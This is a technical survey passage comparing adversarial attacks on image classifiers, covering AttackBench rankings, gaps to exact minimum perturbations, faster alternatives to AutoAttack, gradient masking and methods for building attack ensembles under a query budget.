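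Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, APGD scored highest, with 98.0 in 1,086 seconds. PDPGD scored 97.3 in 339 seconds, less than a third of the time, even though it made more queries (1,998 compared with 1,366). EAD, an attack related to Carlini and Wagner's that favours changes with a small ℓ1 norm, scored 90.7 in 78 seconds, which is about seven points lower than APGD but about 14 times as fast.

Under ℓ0, the faster attack lost more reliability. VFGA, a sparse attack that stops early, needed 406 queries and 106 seconds on CIFAR-10, while σ-zero needed 1,998 queries and 292 seconds. VFGA scored 80.2 and σ-zero scored 98.4. With no limit on ε, VFGA's success rate fell from 94.4% on CIFAR-10 to 63.6% on ImageNet, while σ-zero still succeeded on every image. The main table gives VFGA a score of 71.2 on ImageNet, but the scores printed beside the curves for the four individual models average only 46.9, which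 fits the success rate better.

An attack's rank can depend on a single model. The original version of FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, scored at least 95 on four of the five CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞. On the k-winners-take-all network it scored 0.8, which lowered its average to 77.7 and kept it out of the top five. DeepFool scored 0.9 on the same network. Both attacks rely on linear estimates, which are worthless when gradients are noisy. FAB's overall rank greatly understates how good a choice it is for a model with well-behaved gradients.

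### Which attacks came first

Four attacks share the eight first places, and only ℓ1 has different winners on the two data sets.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | σ-zero, 99.8 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 98.0 |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9 | DDN, 98.6 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD, targeted, 97.6 | APGD, targeted, 99.2 |

(Untargeted APGD tied with DDN on CIFAR-10. Members of the benchmark's team developed σ-zero and DDN, and only six implementations competed under ℓ0.)

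*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as a small group that consistently outperforms the rest, but this is true of PDPGD only under some norms. It scored 39.3 under ℓ0 on CIFAR-10.

Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient, so the length of a step doesn't depend on the gradient's size. None of them keeps its step size fixed. Fewer use momentum or Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel value separately. The benchmark didn't vary one ingredient at a time, so these patterns don't show which ingredients made the attacks successful. Rescaling fits the earlier evidence that small gradients can stall an attack that moves in proportion to them. The advantage of a shrinking step looks smaller, since ordinary PGD, which uses a fixed step, scored 93.2 under ℓ∞.

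New attacks can be added to the ranking without rerunning the old ones. However, in August 2025 the AttackBench website still listed the same 20 attacks and 102 implementations as the paper. A new attack that finds smaller changes would lower the scores of existing attacks, because scores are relative to the best known result.

### The same attack in different libraries

APGD's original code scored 90.9 under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, while the version in ART, another widely used library, scored 26. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the number of starting points, which is one in the original and five in ART. The extra restarts use up the queries at the first few values of ε, so the search never reaches the smaller ones. ART's default settings suit this search badly, but restarts normally make an attack stronger, and its version might do well for a tester who runs it at a single ε without a tight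 query limit.

On ImageNet, AdvLib's untargeted APGD scored 97.0 under ℓ∞ and the original version scored 39.1. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original uses cross-entropy. The difference in loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-10 the original averages 97.5 and AdvLib's version 96.2.

The Brendel-Bethge attack ranked last or near last under three norms, with scores between 31 and 38. The problem seems to be how it starts. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2, it made 634 forward passes per image and no backward passes, so it never began to follow the decision boundary. Its success rate of 5.4% almost exactly matches the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. On a network where it did begin to follow the boundary, it succeeded on 92% of the images under ℓ∞ and scored 90.7. The attack's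 original code was no more reliable, since it crashes unless it finds a misclassified starting point for every image in the batch.

Some other faults were simple programming errors. One library's DeepFool crashed when an image belonged to the last class, and another's FMN crashed under ℓ0. Crashes are easy to notice, unlike an implementation that finishes but finds changes that are too large.

### Putting a price on time

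A cap on queries treats an attack that uses 1,900 of them the same as one that uses 200. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, instead added computing time to the cost of an attack:

cost = size of the change + θ · time

The number θ sets how much time matters. Suppose one attack finds a change of size 0.20 in 0.1 units of time and another finds a change of size 0.15 in 0.3 units. If time is ignored (θ = 0), the second attack is better. At θ = 1, size plus time is 0.30 for the first attack and 0.45 for the second, so the first is better. The two tie at θ = 0.25. Sheatsley and colleagues tried values of θ from 0 to 2.

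They also split eight known attacks into six parts: a loss (4 options), a rule for reweighting the gradient (3), a norm (3), an optional random start (2), an optional change of variables that keeps pixel values valid (2), and an optimiser that turns gradients into steps (4). Recombining these parts gave 576 attacks, 568 of them new. All ran in the same framework, so differences between libraries could not distort the times. The data covered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, phishing websites, malware and two sets of network traffic.

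No combination was best at every budget. On MNIST, some new combinations beat the known attacks by a wide margin when the aim was to push accuracy below 1% and computing time was not counted. The best ℓ2 combination needed a perturbation limit half as large as Carlini and Wagner's attack did. Under ℓ∞, the improvement over APGD was only 8%. DeepFool and FAB failed this test completely because they always left a few images correctly classified, even though they broke most images with very small changes. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that the test was too crude. They based their main ranking on the area between an attack's curve of accuracy against budget and the lowest curve that any attack achieved, a measure similar to the optimality score.

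The effect of penalizing running time depended on the norm. Under ℓ∞, the ranking hardly changed between θ = 0 (no time penalty) and θ = 2, so the attacks that found the smallest perturbations were also fast enough to stay ahead. Under ℓ2, the ranking shifted gradually as the penalty grew. Under ℓ0, it changed as soon as there was any penalty. Most attacks converged in fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps allowed, which suggests that many testers could stop their runs early without losing much.

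Rankings also carried over poorly from one data set or kind of model to another. The order of attacks on CIFAR-10 had little in common with the order on any other data set. On MNIST under ℓ2, when computing time didn't count, the ten best attacks on an ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. An attack that does well on undefended models may therefore be a poor choice for testing a defended one.

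Sheatsley and colleagues then compared the individual parts of attacks in 1,690 statistical tests. The change of variables from Carlini and Wagner's attack made results worse in all 86 comparisons with a clear outcome. A random start helped in 51 of 83. Adam won half of the 503 comparisons between optimisers, more than any other, but few of the leading attacks in *AttackBench* used it. The two findings may be compatible, because Adam adjusts its step length during the run and the leading attacks do the same by other means.

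On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy beat the DLR loss in 96% of the paired comparisons, which is harder to reconcile with Croce and Hein's finding that the DLR loss was better on average. The results probably differ because the paired comparisons cover hundreds of combinations, including many that nobody would choose, and a component that improves a typical combination may not be part of the best one.

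### How close do attacks come to the true minimum?

The optimality score measures the distance to the best known result, and every attack in the benchmark may have missed a smaller change. For very small networks, exact verification can determine whether one exists.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, trained two copies of an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, one of them adversarially. They ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes. They then used an exact verifier in a binary search over distances to find the true minimum to within 0.001.

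| Network and norm | Cases solved exactly | Average distance, attack | Average distance, true minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

(For the undefended network under ℓ1, the verifier finished only 6 of the 90 cases, too few for a useful average.)

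Some errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, and for one image of a 9 the gap was between 21% and 47%, depending on the target class. In the worst cases, the first gradient steps led away from the nearest adversarial example, and the attack reached a more distant one instead. A small push in the right direction was enough to correct this, but an attacker would not know that direction in advance, and random pushes did not help much. More restarts would therefore be an inefficient remedy.

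Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made a much larger comparison under ℓ∞, with about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained nine small networks per data set, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each, and computed exact distances with the method of Tjeng and colleagues. They left out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases for which the solver failed to prove the minimum. They ran most attacks with both slow and fast settings. The table shows how much the average distance exceeded the true minimum.

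| Attack | MNIST, slow | MNIST, fast | CIFAR-10, slow | CIFAR-10, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44.4% | 44.4% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 21.6% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 17.5% | 22.6% | 10.7% | 17.4% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 18.7% | 508.7% | 50.6% |
| Best result for each image | 4.1% | 4.7% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

(FGSM and DeepFool had the same settings both times. The last row also includes the basic iterative method and random noise.)

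Extra steps often improved the results very little. On CIFAR-10, PGD took 200 steps at each ε with the fast settings and 5,000 with the slow ones, but taking 25 times as many steps reduced the excess by less than a point. The Brendel-Bethge attack did far worse with the slow settings, which combined more steps with a step length 100 times smaller, so the attack probably stopped far from the original image. Taking the best result for each image was more accurate than any single attack, even with the fast settings.

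In Marro and Lombardi's tests, DeepFool was the most accurate single attack on CIFAR-10, though it scored only 46.8 in *AttackBench*. The difference is probably mainly due to the networks. The CIFAR-10 models Marro and Lombardi tested have two or three layers, so a linear approximation holds over a longer distance than in a deep network, and none was designed to mask gradients. They also set DeepFool to stop closer to the boundary than usual. Their result shows that a fast attack can be accurate on a simple model, but it doesn't reliably predict accuracy on larger ones.

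If the true distances were spread evenly between 0 and 2ε, true robust accuracy at ε would be 50%. An attack that overestimated every distance by 2% would miss only the images whose true distances are just below ε, giving an estimate of 51%. DeepFool's excess of 6.1% would give 53%, and FGSM's 31.8% would give 62%. Real errors vary between images, so an estimate can be further off than the average excess suggests.

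Comparisons between models remain fair if an attack overestimates every model's robustness by the same proportion. In the 35 cases that the verifier solved for both of their networks under ℓ∞, Carlini and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the average distance by a factor of 4.3 according to the attack, close to the true factor of 4.2. However, Marro and Lombardi found that, for all six of their architectures, the best attack result for each image was further from the true minimum on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. In the worst case, an MNIST architecture, the excess rose from 4.5% to 8.8%. Attacks would then slightly overstate how much more robust the defended model is.

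Marro and Lombardi's project used about 45,000 processor-core hours, mostly on networks with fewer than 20,000 parameters. The attacks with fast settings took about eight hours on a desktop computer. The networks in *AttackBench* are far too large for this exact check, so the gap between its best known results and the true minimum remains unmeasured.

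## Can one attack be both fast and reliable?

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. Several newer attacks are claimed to achieve nearly the same result with far less computation.

On most adversarially trained models, AutoAttack's nine targeted APGD runs alone break nearly every image that the full attack breaks. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, put the full attack at 9,727 passes for an image that survives all four parts, and the targeted runs account for only 1,800 of them. A tester who used only the targeted runs would get almost the same result with less than a fifth of the passes on such an image.

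### Attacking fewer classes

The minimum-margin attack, by Gao and colleagues, uses only targeted runs. It ranks the wrong classes by the probability the model gives them on the original image and targets the most likely one first. Each run tries to reduce the correct class's lead over the target, measured in raw logits, and uses APGD's rule for halving the step size. Once a run succeeds, the attack moves on to the next image. The fastest version tries three classes with 20 steps each, so an image that survives all three runs takes about 120 queries.

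The table gives robust accuracy and running time for adversarially trained networks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | CIFAR-10, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-margin, 3 classes, 20 steps | 46.69%, 126 s | 22.98%, 91 s | 49.15%, 332 s | 50.26%, 796 s |
| Minimum-margin, 5 classes, 20 steps | 46.34%, 182 s | 22.72%, 137 s | 48.69%, 587 s | 49.99%, 1,342 s |
| Minimum-margin, 9 classes, 100 steps | 46.11%, 1,421 s | 22.53%, 746 s | 47.29%, 4,431 s | 49.82%, 10,773 s |
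| AutoAttack, untargeted | 46.43%, 3,885 s | 23.07%, 2,187 s | 48.44%, 11,146 s | 50.21%, 29,637 s |
| AutoAttack, targeted | 46.12%, 5,970 s | 22.53%, 2,967 s | 47.36%, 25,116 s | 49.82%, 40,178 s |

Gao and colleagues say their attack performs comparably to AutoAttack in 3% of the time. That figure comes from comparing their three-class version with untargeted AutoAttack, and the two give estimates of 46.69% and 46.43% on CIFAR-10. Compared with AutoAttack's standard targeted version, the attack takes 2% of the time, but the gap grows to 0.57 points. On SVHN the gap is 1.79 points, which is enough to rank two similar models in the wrong order.

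The nine-class version never gave a higher estimate than targeted AutoAttack and took 18% to 27% as long. On CIFAR-10, switching to it from AutoAttack saves 4,549 seconds without raising the estimate. The three-class version saves another 1,295 seconds but raises the estimate by 0.58 points. Nearly four-fifths of the total saving therefore comes from skipping work that would not have changed the result, and the rest comes from accepting a less reliable estimate.

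Stopping at the first success also loses no reliability, because one adversarial example is enough. On CIFAR-10, attacking three classes instead of nine cut the time to 34%, and stopping early cut it further to 24%. Attacking only three classes is less reliable, however, because some images can only be pushed into a less likely class. Ranking the classes better can recover part of this loss. On SVHN, in a test with a fixed step size, robust accuracy was 52.45% with three classes and 51.84% with all nine. When Gao and colleagues ranked the classes after a single FGSM step, three classes gave 52.07%. This closed more than half of the gap with two or three extra queries, but they considered such improvements too limited to adopt.

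The three-class attack is also fast enough for adversarial training, where it takes about twice as long as PGD. A network trained with it had 47.09% robust accuracy under targeted AutoAttack, compared with 46.12% for one trained with PGD.

### Choosing the classes better

DeepFool steps towards the wrong class that appears nearest, which may not be the one with the highest score. MALT (mesoscopic almost linearity targeting), by Melamed and colleagues, uses the same distance estimate to choose targets for APGD. It computes the estimate once, at the original image, for the 100 highest-scoring classes. It then runs APGD for 100 iterations towards each of the nine classes that appear nearest.

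This ranking is useful only if the gradients stay roughly the same between the original image and the adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer networks, under simplifying assumptions about the data and the network. On two larger robust networks, they found that the gradient changed very little in random directions but more in adversarial ones. Even an approximate ranking can help. AutoAttack failed on one ImageNet photograph, but MALT succeeded by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest score, far outside the top nine that AutoAttack targets.

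MALT found every adversarial example that AutoAttack found on nine robust models, plus a few more on most of them. On five ImageNet models, it ran about five times as fast, and its estimates of robust accuracy were 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points lower because it fooled each model on one to three more of the 5,000 test images. On four CIFAR-100 models, it ran 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast, and its estimates were up to 0.07 points lower. Melamed and colleagues used the best of five MALT runs for the CIFAR-100 accuracies, so a single run might do slightly worse.

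MALT is fast because it leaves out FAB, Square and the untargeted run. Its new way of choosing targets adds 100 backward passes to the 1,800 that the nine APGD runs would need anyway, but the better targets make up for the few images that the omitted parts would have broken.

### Using a single run

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, went further and replaced AutoAttack with one run of 100 steps. Their probability margin attack (PMA) maximises p_t − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_t is that of the leading wrong class. The gradient of this loss is

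p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_t · ∇(log p_t)

The first term is the cross-entropy gradient, which pushes the image away from the correct class and towards all the wrong ones. The second pushes it towards the leading wrong class and gets more weight as that class becomes more likely. The attack uses just one of the two probabilities for its first 25 steps and their difference for the other 75.

Xie and colleagues tested PMA on 29 of the top-ranked models on RobustBench. It took about 3% of AutoAttack's time, and its estimates averaged 0.12 points higher, by my calculation from their results.

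The largest gap was 0.37 points, and on two CIFAR-10 models PMA's estimate was slightly lower than AutoAttack's. Adding nine targeted APGD runs gave lower estimates than AutoAttack on every model and took 25% of AutoAttack's time, about the same share as the nine-class minimum-margin attack.

Gaps this small are hard to interpret because AutoAttack also fails on some images that other attacks can break. Xie and colleagues ran a combination of 17 attacks against ten CIFAR-10 models. Robust accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack on nine of the models and 0.99 points lower on the tenth.

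### Giving up on some images

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced Adaptive Auto Attack, which changed where the runs start and which images they cover. The attack restarts PGD many times with a margin loss. Before each run, it gives every class a weight and takes seven steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits. For example, weights of −0.5 for the correct class and 0.8 for one wrong class move the image towards that wrong class.

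The weights are random in the first run. The attack then records which weights led to success on this model. In later runs, it uses their signs to choose the weights for the correct class and one randomly selected wrong class, and leaves the others random.

It also drops images that look too hard to break. At each restart, it sorts the images by loss and drops those furthest from being misclassified. The share it drops rises from 10% at the first restart to 97% near the end, while the remaining images get longer runs. Images that never break take up most of AutoAttack's queries, so dropping them can save many queries, and the result stays the same if the attack drops only those images.

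The risk is that a dropped image counts as robust even if a longer search would have broken it. Liu and colleagues checked the rule on five models by attacking every image for 2,000 iterations. Most of the images that broke late had first moved towards the top of the ranking. But this check counts an image as hard if one particular attack fails on it, so it misses images that only a different attack would break.

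In their tests, the method was faster than AutoAttack with no visible loss of reliability. Its estimates of robust accuracy were lower than AutoAttack's on all 35 CIFAR-10 defences and all 12 CIFAR-100 defences, by 0.1 points on average. It made 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. On seven robust ImageNet models, it made only four to five times fewer passes in total. The attack also won a 2021 competition with 1,681 teams, in which the organisers ran all the entries on their own platform.

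The learned starting directions explain little of the saving on ordinary defences. With 150 iterations per image, they lowered robust accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.18 points compared with random directions on seven such defences. A simpler attack with random directions, 100 iterations and no dropping of images came within about a point of AutoAttack on 31 of the 35 CIFAR-10 defences. Most of AutoAttack's extra work was therefore unnecessary on those 31, where learned directions and dropping images mainly helped to close the remaining gap of a fraction of a point.

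### Breaking the easy images sooner

SuperDeepFool, by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, corrects the direction of DeepFool's change. Once DeepFool has crossed the decision boundary, SuperDeepFool computes the gradient there and keeps only the part of the change that lies along that gradient. Suppose DeepFool has changed two pixel values by (3, 4), a distance of 5, and the gradient depends only on the second value. The correction reduces the change to (0, 4), a distance of 4. This is the nearest point on the boundary if the boundary is flat. If it is curved, the model may classify the new point correctly again, and the attack then repeats both steps.

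On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, SuperDeepFool found a median ℓ2 change of 0.80 with 49 gradient computations. DeepFool's median was 1.36 with 34 computations, and FAB's was 0.81 with 900.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran up to ten iterations of SuperDeepFool before AutoAttack. If SuperDeepFool makes the model misclassify an image with a perturbation within the size limit, that image skips AutoAttack's four attacks, which still run in full on the remaining images. The combination was up to twice as fast as AutoAttack alone, with no loss of reliability.

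A saving that large is possible only when few images survive. If half the images survive AutoAttack, the average is about 4,960 queries per image, nearly all of them on the survivors. Even a first attack that broke the other half without using any queries would lower this only to about 4,860, a saving of 2%. This fits the finding that the speed-up grew with the perturbation size, since fewer images survive larger perturbations.

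Another version of AutoAttack replaced the targeted APGD runs with SuperDeepFool. On six adversarially trained models under the ℓ2 norm, this cut the number of gradient computations by a factor of 1.3 to 2.9. But robust accuracy rose from 67.6% to 68.4% on one model, so the new sequence missed images that the original had broken. On two others it fell by about four points, which is odd because a separate check on 1,000 images found that the two attacks broke nearly the same ones. The gradient count also leaves out Square's 5,000 forward passes, the largest part of AutoAttack's work on a surviving image.

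### Do the savings hold up when gradients are masked?

One reason to trust AutoAttack on models that mask their gradients is that it includes Square, which needs no gradients (*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 2025). The minimum-margin attack, MALT and PMA all leave Square out, and the evidence for them comes mainly from adversarially trained models, where masking is less of a problem.

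On Croce and Hein's discontinuous network, the targeted APGD runs alone gave an estimate about 14 points higher than all four parts together. An attack that uses only targeted runs could overestimate such a model's robustness by a similar amount.

PMA may also fail against defensive distillation, as cross-entropy attacks do, because both terms of its loss gradient nearly vanish when the model is almost certain of the correct class. The minimum-margin attack avoids this problem by using raw logits.

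Adaptive Auto Attack has the best evidence on masked gradients. The table compares one ordinary defence with the four on which the attack's advantage shrank most. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in all four except sensible adversarial learning.

| CIFAR-10 defence | Random directions, 100 iterations | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack | Passes per image, AutoAttack | Passes per image, Adaptive Auto Attack |
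|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra data | 66.06% | 65.88% | 65.78% | 6,410 | 669 |
| Feature scattering | 42.91% | 36.62% | 36.31% | 3,820 | 1,646 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 49.35% | 36.45% | 36.21% | 3,850 | 1,673 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 43.15% | 34.22% | 34.00% | 3,600 | 1,591 |
| Manifold regularisation | 19.73% | 1.35% | 0.89% | 540 | 333 |

The simpler attack with random directions was nearly as good as AutoAttack on the ordinary defence but overestimated robust accuracy by 6 to 18 points on the other four. Adaptive Auto Attack remained reliable on all four, but its saving in computation fell from nearly tenfold to about twofold. On three of them, it made more than twice as many passes per image as on the ordinary defence, even though far fewer images survived the attack. This suggests that it ran longer on those three, although Liu and colleagues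 report using the same settings throughout.

Learned directions matter more on these models. With 150 iterations, they lowered robust accuracy on adversarial interpolation from 42.5% to 40.0%, while the opposite directions raised it to 55.5%. On manifold regularisation, successful runs tended to start by making the model more confident in the correct class, which an attacker would be unlikely to try deliberately. But the attack still depends on gradients, so these results don't show that it would work on a defence whose gradients are zero or mostly noise.

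SuperDeepFool is also vulnerable to gradient masking, as Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge. If it fails when run before AutoAttack, it wastes only a few queries because the other attacks still run, but using it to replace targeted APGD removes one of AutoAttack's safeguards.

### What testers do in practice

Recent papers often save time by running AutoAttack on fewer images instead of switching to another attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses 1,024 images per model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images, leaves out FAB and cuts the number of attack steps from 100 to 40. Its robust accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench.

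Testing on fewer images adds random error but doesn't weaken the attack. With 2,500 of 10,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 0.9 points, more than the three-class minimum-margin attack lost on CIFAR-10. Comparisons between models are more precise when every model is tested on the same images, as in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. The shortened test in that paper also keeps Square, an attack that doesn't use gradients, so it retains some protection against masked gradients.

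## How should a computing budget be divided among several attacks?

Combining attacks image by image also helps when they search for the smallest change. Suppose attack A finds changes of size 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 for three images, and attack B finds 0.6, 0.5 and 1.6. The averages are 0.93 for A and 0.90 for B. Taking the smaller change for each image lowers the average to 0.80, so adding A improves on B alone even though A is weaker on average.

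Croce and Hein gave two reasons for putting different attacks into AutoAttack. Some models resist one attack almost completely but not the others, and attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different images. Their results suggest that the first reason matters more, so using several attacks mainly protects the tester against picking the wrong one. On 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255, running all four attacks lowered robust accuracy by a median of 0.03 points compared with running the best single attack, and by 2.2 points at most. But a tester who relied on APGD with cross-entropy alone would have overestimated robust accuracy by more than ten points on seven of those models.

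With a fixed computing budget, running one attack leaves fewer queries for the others. The best attack to add to a first one may not be the second strongest, because the two strongest may break mostly the same images. Suppose A breaks 50 of 100 images, B breaks 48 and C breaks 30. If B breaks only one image that A misses and C breaks six, C is the better addition, since A and C together break 56 images while A and B break 51.

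### Searching for a good combination

In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran attacks in a chain instead of side by side. Each attack starts from the image the previous one produced, which may already lie close to the decision boundary. Between attacks, the method pulls the image back within ε if necessary. A search chooses each attack in the chain, along with its perturbation size and number of steps. With six ℓ∞ attacks, an option to do nothing and eight values for each setting, there are about 90 million possible chains of three.

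Mao and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for chains of attacks. It keeps a population of chains, recombines and alters them, and favours those that succeed on many images in few steps. The best ℓ∞ chain it found takes 50 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes, then 25 more towards each, and finally 125 steps with a margin loss. The table gives results for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on which they ran the search.

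| Attack | Gradient computations | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best single attack | 900 | 50.12% |
| Three attacks side by side | 800 | 49.58% |
| Chain of three attacks | 800 | 49.18% |
| AutoAttack | 4,850 | 49.25% |

The same chain also gave lower estimates of robust accuracy than AutoAttack on six other models, by 0.08 to 0.68 points. Finding the chain took three days on one graphics processor. A random search of 100 chains took eight hours, but its best chain left robust accuracy at 52.09%, which made it a slightly weaker attack than ordinary PGD with restarts.

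Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a simpler method, AutoAE, in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. It starts with an empty set, considers every attack in a pool with every permitted number of steps, and adds the combination with the highest value of

(increase in success rate) / (steps added)

It repeats this until no addition helps or the set would exceed 1,000 steps. The attacks run side by side, each on the original image.

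This greedy rule has a guarantee because the number of new images an attack would break never rises as the set grows. Suppose the best possible set takes T steps, and the current set's success rate is lower by Δ. Adding the whole best set would gain at least Δ/T per step, so at least one of its attacks must gain that much per step on its own. The greedy rule picks an attack at least as good. Adding an attack that takes t steps therefore leaves at most 1 − t/T of the gap, and after T steps at most 1/e of it remains, or about 37%. The set then achieves at least 63% of the best possible success rate. This guarantee is weak, since it ensures only about 32% if the best possible rate is 50%, and it holds only for the model and images used to build the set.

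In practice, AutoAE did much better than the guarantee. Liu, Peng and Tang built one set of attacks for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single older CIFAR-10 model, and ran them unchanged on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. Their estimates of robust accuracy were never higher than AutoAttack's, and on 29 defences they were lower than the best figure known at the time. But the median gain over AutoAttack was only 0.04 points, and the largest was 3.3. The main benefit was reaching a similar result with fewer steps. Building a set also took about half the computing time of Mao and colleagues' search.

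They also built a set specifically for the leading CIFAR-10 defence and reported a robust accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 66.5% for their general set. This 20-point difference is more likely an error than a real gain. The special set consists of four standard attacks, all from the same pool, and when Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks, they lowered AutoAttack's estimates by less than one point on each of ten CIFAR-10 models.

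Another option is to replace one attack in a fixed set. *SDM* (2026) replaces APGD in AutoAttack with a newer attack and reports that this makes the set 0.41% stronger on average. On its own, the new attack was 0.25% weaker than the original AutoAttack but used 15% to 20% as much computation.

### When the fixed set contains the wrong attacks

These gains are small because most of the models have usable gradients, and AutoAttack already works well on them. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) included more unusual defences in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. Their search also covers loss functions and changes to the model under attack, such as removing a layer that masks gradients. It chooses three attacks one after another, judging each only on images that the earlier ones failed to break. To save time, it tries 64 candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter,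 tests those on twice as many images, and repeats this until one is left.

On five leading RobustBench models, the resulting attacks came within 0.1 points of AutoAttack and ran about 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast. However, finding the attacks took 9 to 13 hours per model. With search time included, the method was slower than AutoAttack on all 24 defences tested.

The search lowered robust accuracy by at least three percentage points on ten of the 24 defences. Most of these ten mask their gradients, add randomness or try to detect adversarial examples. For one that rejects suspicious inputs, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 77.6% after 101 minutes. Three attacks chosen by the search lowered this to 39.5% in 108 minutes, and eight attacks lowered it to 26.9% in 205 minutes. AutoAttack and the three chosen attacks took almost the same time, so the choice of attacks mattered more than the amount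 of computation in that comparison.

A time limit can also hide a defence's weakness. Yao and colleagues usually allowed each attack at most three seconds per image. On one defence, this gave a robust accuracy of 63.6%, close to AutoAttack's 64.9%. With a 30-second limit, robust accuracy fell to 17.7%, but running the attacks took 38 hours instead of less than two.

### Dividing queries with Adversarial Frontiers

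AutoAE chooses attacks for a single perturbation size. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended the greedy approach to the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN, PDPGD and σ-zero, though not every attack works under every norm. One of the seven is a new version of APGD that adjusts ε during the run, as FMN does, to search for the smallest adversarial perturbation.

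Scionis and colleagues first ran every attack in the pool on a group of models. They ran each attack once without a target and once towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and most attacks also had five restarts. Each run took up to 1,000 queries. Under ℓ2, this adds up to about 95 runs, or up to 95,000 queries, per image. The smallest change that any run found for each image gives the best known curve for that model. The aim is to come close to this curve with far fewer queries.

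The program records each run's best result every ten queries. These records show what a shorter run would have found, so the search for a good division doesn't need to run any more attacks. It starts with no queries assigned and repeatedly makes the change with the highest value of

(increase in optimality score) / (queries added)

Cinà and colleagues used the optimality score to rank single attacks. Here it is applied to the combined results of the set and averaged over the models.

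Suppose the current score is 0.960. Adding 200 queries of one attack would raise it to 0.966, and adding 600 of another would raise it to 0.972. The second gain is twice as large but takes three times as many queries, so the rule chooses the first. It then recalculates every gain, because the second attack may be less useful if the first has already found small changes for the same images.

Each run can receive between 100 and 1,000 queries, in steps of 100. The rule can add a restart only if the attack's ordinary run is already in the set, and a run towards a less likely class can't receive more queries than one towards a more likely class. The rule stops when it has used up the computing budget or no addition helps.

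Scionis and colleagues saved the sets at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each set contains the previous one, so a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same runs later. The table shows how the ℓ2 sets divide their queries. ALMA and PDGD balance the size of the change against the need to cause an error, and adjust that balance during the run.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
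|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ALMA, targeted | – | – | 2,000 |
| PDGD | 400 | 500 | 1,000 |
| PDGD, restarts | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| PDGD, targeted | – | 2,200 | 2,500 |
| New APGD, DLR loss | 400 | 700 | 700 |
| The same, restarts | 700 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| New APGD, cross-entropy | 500 | 600 | 600 |
| The same, restarts | – | 300 | 300 |
| The same, targeted | – | – | 200 |

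DDN isn't in the table, although it ranked first under ℓ2 in *AttackBench* on both data sets. The rankings come from different models and settings, but they are compatible, because a strong attack adds little to a set if the other attacks in it already find equally small changes for the same images.

As the computing budget grows, most additions to the sets are repeats of attacks already in them, run from new starting points or with new targets. The only new attack added after the first 4,000 queries is PDPGD under ℓ∞. In the largest sets, restarts take up 78% of the queries under ℓ1 and 73% under ℓ∞. Some attacks get very few queries. For example, FMN's ordinary run gets only 100 in each of the three ℓ1 sets, because running it longer rarely improves the combined result.

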